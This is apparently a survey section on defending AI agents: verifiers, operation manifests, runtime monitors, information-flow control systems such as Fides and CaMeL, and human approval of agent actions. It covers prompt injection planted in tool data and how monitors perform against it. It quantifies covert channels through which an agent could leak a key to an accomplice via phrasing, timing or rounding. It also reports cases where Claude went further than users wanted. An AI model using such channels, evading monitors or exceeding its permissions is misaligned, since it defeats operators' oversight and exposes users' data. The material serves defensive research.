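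A verifier that works as designed can still accept a program that does the wrong thing. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) found nine bugs in widely used eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted, and the developers have since fixed eight of them. One program, filetop, copied 4,096 bytes for each file name, however short the name was, and so passed neighbouring kernel memory to the user. BMC, a networking program, returned the number 2 to let data through. That number means "pass" for incoming traffic but "drop" for outgoing traffic, and BMC returned it for both. The verifier accepts any valid number and has no declaration of the program's task to check it against, so it can't detect that the program does the opposite of what its developers wanted.

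AgenticOS would face the same two kinds of failure. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a contaminated library contains an undocumented operation for raw file access, which Weaver might copy into an agent's table, undoing the restriction. They propose splitting the Logic Shutter into isolated parts, writing it in a language such as Rust that prevents common memory errors, and proving its most important parts correct. The Gateway may be harder to secure because it has to handle web, message and remote-login protocols as well as every agent's credentials. The trusted software therefore includes much more than the small Ghost Kernel.

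Such components may also grow, as the eBPF verifier has. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that the verifier's size and its changes with every kernel release make its correctness increasingly hard to preserve. *Rex* (2025) avoids a separate verifier. Developers write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust, and a small runtime handles what the compiler can't guarantee, such as stopping a program that runs too long. Cai and colleagues object that the kernel has to trust Rust's runtime instead.

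### Programs that arrive with a proof

With proof-carrying code, a program's supplier finds the proof and sends it with the program. The host only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

Sun (2025), in the Linux patch proposal *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, applies this to programs that the eBPF verifier would otherwise reject. When the verifier can't establish that a step is safe, it writes down what would have to be true for the step to go wrong. For the program with two records, that is

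$$0 \le u \le 800 \quad\text{and}\quad u + (800 - u) > 800$$

An outside program called a solver then searches for a proof that the two statements can't both be true. Here the proof is easy because the left side of the second statement is always 800. The kernel checks each step and, if the proof is valid, continues its analysis. In Cai and colleagues' version of this example, the proof has 33 steps.

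Sun reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs pass with this method. The largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, take the kernel up to three seconds to check. The kernel relies only on a checker of about 5,000 lines, not on the solver's more than 500,000, because the checker rejects wrong proofs.

Even in those 5,000 lines, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to describe the checker mathematically. For some steps, the checker accepted the supplier's conclusion without checking it. The researchers showed that an attacker could use forged proofs to get unsafe programs into the kernel. They then wrote a replacement, Keel, with a computer-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. Keel is also 1.3 times as fast as the original. Its guarantee still depends on the compiler and on the eBPF verifier generating the right condition to disprove.

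AgenticOS similarly calls for a "code-intent consistency proof" when someone submits an agent, and Weaver is supposed to check it. The eBPF proofs work because their claims are precise, such as "this write ends by byte 800", but "this agent only does data analysis" can't be stated that precisely. An author could prove that the sales agent calls only the operations in its manifest, but someone would still have to judge whether those operations suit the task.

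### Existing software and useful programs

Most agent software would need changes to run inside AgenticOS. A Python agent that analyses sales figures would typically import libraries that open files and load compiled code, and AgenticOS does not provide the system calls for either. Zhao and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest moving suitable tasks over gradually, while keeping existing applications for development and for people to use directly. They also expect each operation to be slower than an ordinary system call, because a request may pass through several components. McCann's simpler interpreter adds little time to a typical web request, but nobody has timed AgenticOS.

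Other systems restrict programs with less disruption. Capsicum, a feature of the FreeBSD operating system, lets a program open the files it needs and then enter a mode in which it can no longer open others by name. Developers can often add this to existing programs with modest changes. WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that web browsers routinely use to run code from untrusted websites. A WebAssembly program can call only the outside functions that its host supplies, much like an agent with a generated table. Zhao and colleagues suggest WebAssembly as one possible basis for the Agent Capsule. Neither system determines which files or functions a given task requires, which is the manifest's role in AgenticOS.

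Some useful agents are hard to restrict to a short list of operations. A coding assistant, for example, has to run the code it writes. AgenticOS offers it `ApplyPatch`, which changes source files, and `RunUnitTest`, which runs a test. An agent with both operations can write a test containing arbitrary code and have the system run it, which nearly restores the general execute call that the design removes. The test would need its own sandbox, with an equally short list of operations.

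### Manifests that request too much

An author who wants the sales agent to upload data can declare network access. Everything the agent does is then within its manifest, and Weaver will generate the operations it needs. The restriction is only as tight as the manifest, so somebody has to compare the requested access with the task. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests come from a trusted source, which excludes the problem from their security analysis. But this assumption is hard to reconcile with their own example of intent drift, in which an agent submits a misleading manifest.

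Requests for more access than a task needs are already common in less restrictive systems. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, and that most programs connecting to such servers give users no easy way to select a few. Nearly all of these programs also enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. If an update adds a tool that deletes code repositories, the agent can use it without anyone's approval. AgenticOS would prevent this by requiring a new skill to be analyzed, tested and signed before any agent can declare it.

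Broad permission categories make overreach hard to detect. *AgentBound* (2025) applied Android's permission system to MCP servers and found that 90.5% of the resulting manifests included internet access. A reviewer learns little from such a common permission. A manifest that names one domain and one type of data gives the reviewer more specific claims to check, but takes longer to write and read.

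*AgentBound* also generates manifests automatically from source code, which would save authors much of that work. Developers judged the generated manifests 80.9% accurate and reported no missing permissions. In a separate comparison with human-written manifests for 48 servers, 787 of 816 entries matched, though that count includes permissions that both manifests left out.

However, a generated manifest should not serve as the agent's declaration. An accurate generator would list network access for the uploading sales agent because the code uses it, so the agent would comply with its manifest. The generated manifest is more useful when compared with one written from the task alone. Network access would appear only in the generated one, and a reviewer could ask why the code uses it.

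### Permitted operations that combine into a leak

A manifest can be reasonable line by line and still allow harm. Zhao and colleagues give this sequence as an example:

```
FetchJSON -> ModelSummarize -> WriteDeclaredDoc -> UploadArtifact
```

Suppose the sales agent is allowed to fetch figures from an internal service, summarise them with a language model, write a report and upload it to a website for business partners. The manifest lists each of these operations, and each call looks normal in the log. But if the agent fetches next year's confidential prices and includes them in the summary, it discloses them to the partners when it uploads the report. The summary can reword the original text and still contain every price, so a filter that searches the upload for copied passages may find nothing.

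This is why $\text{reach}(G)$ covers sequences as well as single operations. With 28 operations there are $28^4 = 614{,}656$ possible sequences of four calls, too many for a person to review. Zhao and colleagues propose that Weaver draw a graph instead. Each operation is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first operation's output can become the second's input. Weaver then looks for any path from a sensitive source to an operation that sends data out. A computer can search such a graph almost instantly.

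The search would find the leak, but it would also flag the honest agent, because the company wants that agent to fetch, summarise, write and upload. The two runs differ only in which figures the agent fetched. Rejecting every such path would rule out most agents that report to anyone outside the company. The alternatives are to ask a person before each upload, or to label the confidential prices and track the label as the data moves.

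Checking one manifest at a time can miss a path that runs through two agents. Suppose one agent may read the confidential price list and write an internal report, but has no network access. A second agent may read internal reports and upload them to the partners' website, but has no access to the price list. Separate graphs for the two agents would show no route from the price list to the website. To catch this, the system would have to draw one graph for all the agents that share files, or keep the label on the report after the first agent has finished.

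## Checking a running agent: monitors, data flow and human approval

In the confidential price list example, both agents stay within their manifests. Whether they leak anything depends on which data they handle during the run. A *runtime monitor* can check this by inspecting each action before it takes effect, and it can block the action.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it has a record of a program's steps so far but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different data.

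One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send anything after reading a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read", switches to "file read" at the first read, and from then on blocks every attempt to send.

Schneider proves that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a *safety property*. Whether a run breaks such a rule depends on that run alone. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never upload the table" qualifies, but "eventually draw the chart" does not, because the agent may still draw it later. A one-minute deadline would make the rule checkable, but stopping the agent at the deadline would not produce a chart.

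A monitor that watches a single run can't enforce secrecy, because whether the run leaks information depends on what the agent would have done with different data. Suppose the sales agent emails the sentence "Sales were steady" to a supplier. If it writes that sentence every month, the supplier learns nothing. But if it writes "steady" when a particular client is in the table and "stable" when the client is not, the sentence reveals that the client is there. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases because it sees an identical run in both.

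A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages after the agent reads the table. This prevents the agent from revealing the table in a message, but it also blocks a harmless note that the job is finished.

### Comparing behaviour with an agent's purpose

A rule such as "use email only for sales reporting" is harder to check, because it requires judging what each email is for. Copty and colleagues at Microsoft have a language model make that judgement by comparing the agent's behaviour with the intent profile they use to define drift.

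A model extracts the profile from the policies and settings that govern the agent, and divides it into five parts: the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and under what conditions, the data it may use, and forbidden behaviour. The sales agent's profile might list its purpose as summarising monthly sales for the sales team, allow it to read one table, and forbid it from contacting anyone outside the company. The model extracts the profile once per agent, and again whenever the policies or settings change.

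The first experiment tested whether a profile helps a model classify requests before the agent acts on them. There were four classes:

- *Benign* requests fit the agent's job, such as asking the sales agent for June's totals.
- *Out-of-scope* requests are harmless but outside the job, such as asking it to plan a holiday.
- *Abusive* requests deliberately try to turn the agent to another use without attacking anything.
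- *Malicious* requests have an explicit attack as their goal, such as extracting passwords.

Copty and colleagues chose each sample's class first, then had GPT-5.4 write a matching request, along with the policies and settings of the agent receiving it. Of 1,000 candidates, 11 failed automatic checks and a second model, MAI-Thinking-1, rejected another 102, which left 887 samples across 35 invented agents. The researchers read 100 of these and agreed with the labels on 98.

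The main measure is *macro-F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four classes, so a classifier cannot score well by ignoring a difficult class.

| What the classifier received | Malicious | Abusive | Out-of-scope | Benign | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request and its context | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% | 43% |
| The same, with the raw policies and configuration | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% | 45% |
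| The same, with the profile instead of the raw documents | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% | 79% |

The raw documents contain everything that went into the profile, but they added only two points. Without a profile, the classifier labeled most out-of-scope requests benign, perhaps because a description of what an agent does rarely states what the agent should refuse.

Part of the 34-point gain may come from how the researchers built the test. MAI-Thinking-1 wrote the profiles and had also filtered the samples, so the benchmark may favour its interpretation of the policies. The experiment measured how well a model sorts requests, but an agent that receives a bad request may still refuse it.

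The second experiment examined behaviour in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services, in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Copty and colleagues recorded 10,536 runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. All but 97 runs contained an attack, and 2,480 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo determines success from the final state of the simulated services, so no model has to judge the outcome.

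Each monitor read the record of a finished run and gave it a score for how malicious it looked. The researchers compared the monitors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen other run:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{attack}} > s_{\text{other}})$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The monitor with a profile scored 0.949. AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, scored 0.909 after the researchers changed it to give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

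An operator who has to pick a cut-off might still prefer AlignmentCheck. At a cut-off of 0.5, the profile-based monitor caught 93.3% of successful attacks and AlignmentCheck caught 91.2%. The profile-based monitor's precision was 75.9%, which works out to about 735 false alarms, while AlignmentCheck's was 95.9%, or about 97 false alarms. The profile-based monitor would need a stricter cut-off to be practical.

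AlignmentCheck's published figures imply that the attacks it missed scored lower, on average, than about nine in ten of the other runs. Lowering its cut-off would therefore catch few of those attacks without also flagging most of the harmless runs.

Both monitors reviewed runs that were already over, so neither prevented anything. The results may change once a monitor blocks actions, because a blocked agent may try another route. Ray shows that error rates measured on runs without blocking need not predict how a monitor performs when it intervenes. The experiment also included only 97 runs without attacks, so it gives little indication of how often the monitors would interrupt ordinary work.

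### When the profile is incomplete or wrong

Copty and colleagues assume that the policies and settings behind a profile are authentic, but not that they are complete or consistent, or that the model summarises them correctly. No experiment measures what happens when a profile is wrong. Some agents in the benchmark have configurations that omit limits set by company policy, but the policy was always available to supply those limits.

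The monitor may raise an alarm every month if the sales agent's profile leaves out its monthly exchange-rate lookup. If the profile leaves out the ban on outside contacts, the monitor may treat an upload to a partner as ordinary sales reporting. A dishonest developer could also describe the upload as part of the agent's workflow, and company policy would override that description only if it ruled out such uploads.

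An error in a profile affects every run of the agent, so it makes sense for a person to review each profile before use. This is manageable because each agent has only one profile, which rarely changes.

### Labels on the sales table

A monitor based on *information flow* labels each piece of data and checks the labels when the agent tries to act, so it does not have to judge the agent's purpose. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Fides's labels record who may read the data and whether an outsider could have tampered with it.

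Suppose the company lets the sales agent read both the sales table and a cost sheet, and email its report. Customers can type comments into one column of the sales table.

| Step | Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a report | The request | Anyone | Yes |
| The agent reads the sales table | The table | Ana, Ben, Chloe | No, because of the comments |
| The agent reads the cost sheet | The sheet | Ben, Chloe, Dan | Yes |
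| The agent combines the two | The report | Ben, Chloe | No |

The report's readers are the people who may read both sources:

$$\{\text{Ana, Ben, Chloe}\} \cap \{\text{Ben, Chloe, Dan}\} = \{\text{Ben, Chloe}\}$$

The report is also untrusted, because one of its sources is.

Fides then applies two rules. The *confidentiality* rule lets the agent send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The agent may email the report to Ben, but not to Ana, who could work out costs from it, or to an outside server. The *integrity* rule allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it.

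The integrity rule guards against prompt injection, such as a customer's comment that tells the agent to send the table elsewhere. If the agent's main model reads that comment, every later decision counts as untrusted and Fides blocks the email. This simple version of the rule would also block the legitimate email to Ben, because the model has to read the table to summarise it.

Fides avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. It stores the table in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The main model can then plan the job without reading the comment:

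```
table   = read_table("sales")
costs   = read_table("costs")
summary = query_llm("Summarise by month", table, costs)
send_message(to="Ben", message=summary)
```

`query_llm` passes the data to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The comment could make this model write a false or empty summary, but the comment cannot choose the recipient or trigger another email. This works only if the company allows untrusted text in the body of a message but requires a trusted recipient.

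In some tasks, such as "email Ben only if sales fell", the main model's next step depends on the data. The quarantined model can then return a yes or no. That answer is too short to contain an injected instruction, so a policy may let the main model act on it.

A single run does not show what the agent would have done with different data. Labels avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter rule, which treats everything the agent used as if it had influenced the result. Even a report that said only "job finished" would therefore get the restrictions of both sources. Researchers call this build-up of unnecessary restrictions *label creep*. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected an output and drops the labels of the others. With one model, it removed half of the label creep at a miss rate of 3.9%, and a policy like the one in Fides still blocked all 34 attack calls in the test. But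 a wrong estimate can remove a label that was needed and let data through.

### What Fides and CaMeL cost in usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 planted instructions succeeded. With both the variables and the rules in place, none succeeded, excluding cases where AgentDojo counted a blocked or permitted action as a successful attack. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

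| Setup | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| Fides with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

The paper's headline gain of 8% is the difference between the last two rows. Fides scores about 34 points lower than an unprotected agent. Better models narrow the gap. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled the variables better.

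CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from data more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model without tools handles untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the policy before making it.

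The strict separation makes some tasks harder. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the privileged model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any of it. For the sales table, the model would need to know the column names in advance, but ordinary tool descriptions often omit them. A company can fix this by adding them once to each tool's description. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that, with one model, CaMeL repeatedly produced plans that ran without errors but left the task unfinished, a problem that better documentation may not fix.

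Recent tests agree that information-flow systems stop most or all of the planted attacks, but they differ on the cost:

- In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a defence without CaMeL's guarantees, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. The percentages fit a set of 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two attacks.
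- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With them, every attack failed, but the share of completed tasks collapsed.
- *SPA* (2026) added flow control to an agent that already planned its actions before reading any data. Successful attacks fell from four to none in 949 runs, while completed tasks fell from 53% to 29%.
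- *APPA* (2026) compared Fides with its own system, which helps the agent find a permitted route after a block. Under the paper's "chaos" conditions, Fides finished 35.8% to 45.0% of tasks without a successful attack, and APPA 69.2% to 76.7%. These figures apply to particular Fides policies, which APPA's developers chose.

The results from *SPA* show that the benefit depends on what other protection an agent has. Losing 24 points of usefulness to stop four attacks in 949 could make sense for a bank's agent but probably not for one that drafts meeting notes. The APPA comparison suggests that much of the loss comes from agents giving up after a block, and that this part can be reduced.

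Information-flow defences cannot stop some attacks. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, the file is supposed to determine the payment, so an attacker who can edit the file can change the payee. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently developed systems all had trouble with the same few cases of this sort, and concluded that these cases show a limit of information-flow defences in general.

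### Leaks through permitted choices

Fides tracks the data that goes into a message, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require banning almost any public action after the agent has read something secret. They also do not address leaks through timing and message length.

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty as the *confinement problem*, which is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. A covert channel defeats confinement by using a feature not meant to carry messages. Zhao and colleagues list four covert channels that remain in AgenticOS, along with countermeasures.

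| Channel | How the sales agent could use it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Send the report at 9:01 for a 0 and at 9:02 for a 1 | Release requests in fixed time windows |
| Size | Write a shorter or longer report | Pad every output to a fixed size |
| Presence | Make or skip an optional exchange-rate request | Limit how often the agent may call each operation |
| Content selection | Write "rose" or "increased" | Require a fixed template |

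Zhao and colleagues aim to make these channels too slow to be useful, but don't expect to close them completely. This raises the question of how slow the channels need to be.

Suppose the agent has found a 128-bit encryption key in its data, and an accomplice receives its reports. The agent can phrase its opening sentence in 16 ways, all acceptable to an ordinary reader. It and the accomplice have agreed which phrasing stands for which group of four bits. Each report then carries

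$$\log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits}$$

The key takes $128 / 4 = 32$ reports. At ten reports a day, the accomplice has it in just over three days. In general, a secret of $k$ bits takes

$$\frac{k}{r \log_2 n} \text{ days}$$

where $r$ is the number of reports per day and $n$ is the number of choices the agent has in each. The table applies this to the 128-bit key.

| What the agent can choose | Bits per report | Ten reports a day | One report a day |
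|---|---|---|---|
| 16 phrasings and 16 sending times | 8 | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| 16 phrasings | 4 | 3.2 days | 32 days |
| 2 phrasings | 1 | 12.8 days | 128 days |
| Nothing | 0 | Never | Never |

The last row is harder to achieve than it looks. A template with one fixed sentence removes the choice of phrasing, but the agent still fills in the figures. If it can round each of twelve monthly totals up or down unnoticed, it can leak 12 bits per report and the whole key in 11 reports. To prevent this, trusted software would have to calculate the totals and send the report on a fixed schedule, which would leave the agent little to do.

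Rate limits protect large amounts of data much better than small secrets. A sales table with 50,000 rows of 100 bytes contains 40 million bits. At 40 bits a day, leaking all of it would take more than 2,700 years. But whether a particular client is in the table is a single bit, which the agent can reveal in its first report. An operator should therefore keep keys and passwords away from the agent altogether, as AgenticOS does.

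### How often people approve what an agent asks

The last layer of defence in AgenticOS relies partly on human approval. The best figures on how people handle approval requests come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

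Users' settings are better evidence than approval rates of whether people read commands before approving them. Approval rates would be high even if people read every command, because most commands are harmless. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

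Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This pattern fits *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention after many routine requests.

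An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. This classifier is the basis of auto mode, which Anthropic was about to make the default, so the company had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own files. No independent study has repeated the experiment. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap, because it is so large.

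In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. When it missed a case, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

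### Saving approval for actions nobody can undo

If reviewers can't check everything, it makes sense for them to focus on actions that can't be undone. If the sales agent writes a bad report to an internal folder, someone can restore the old version, but nobody can retrieve a client list it has emailed to a stranger. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions automatically but need a named person's approval to transfer money, sign contracts or change live systems. The system records who approved each action and under which policy.

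Information-flow labels can help keep requests for human approval rare, because the system has to ask only when an action would break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a planner that takes the rules into account when it chooses its steps. It completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same rules but ignored them when planning.

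Reducing the number of requests will not be enough, however. About 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before fatigue could have built up. The content of the request probably matters too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of those rejections may concern quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people engage with a question they can understand. A question such as "Send a report containing cost data to an address outside the company?" is easier to judge than a line of code.

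The approval request also has to describe what will actually happen. The postmark-mcp package added its hidden BCC recipient inside the tool, after the agent had asked it to send an email, so a person approving the agent's call would have seen only the recipients the agent had named. To show the hidden recipient, the system would have to build the request from the finished message, just before it leaves the company.
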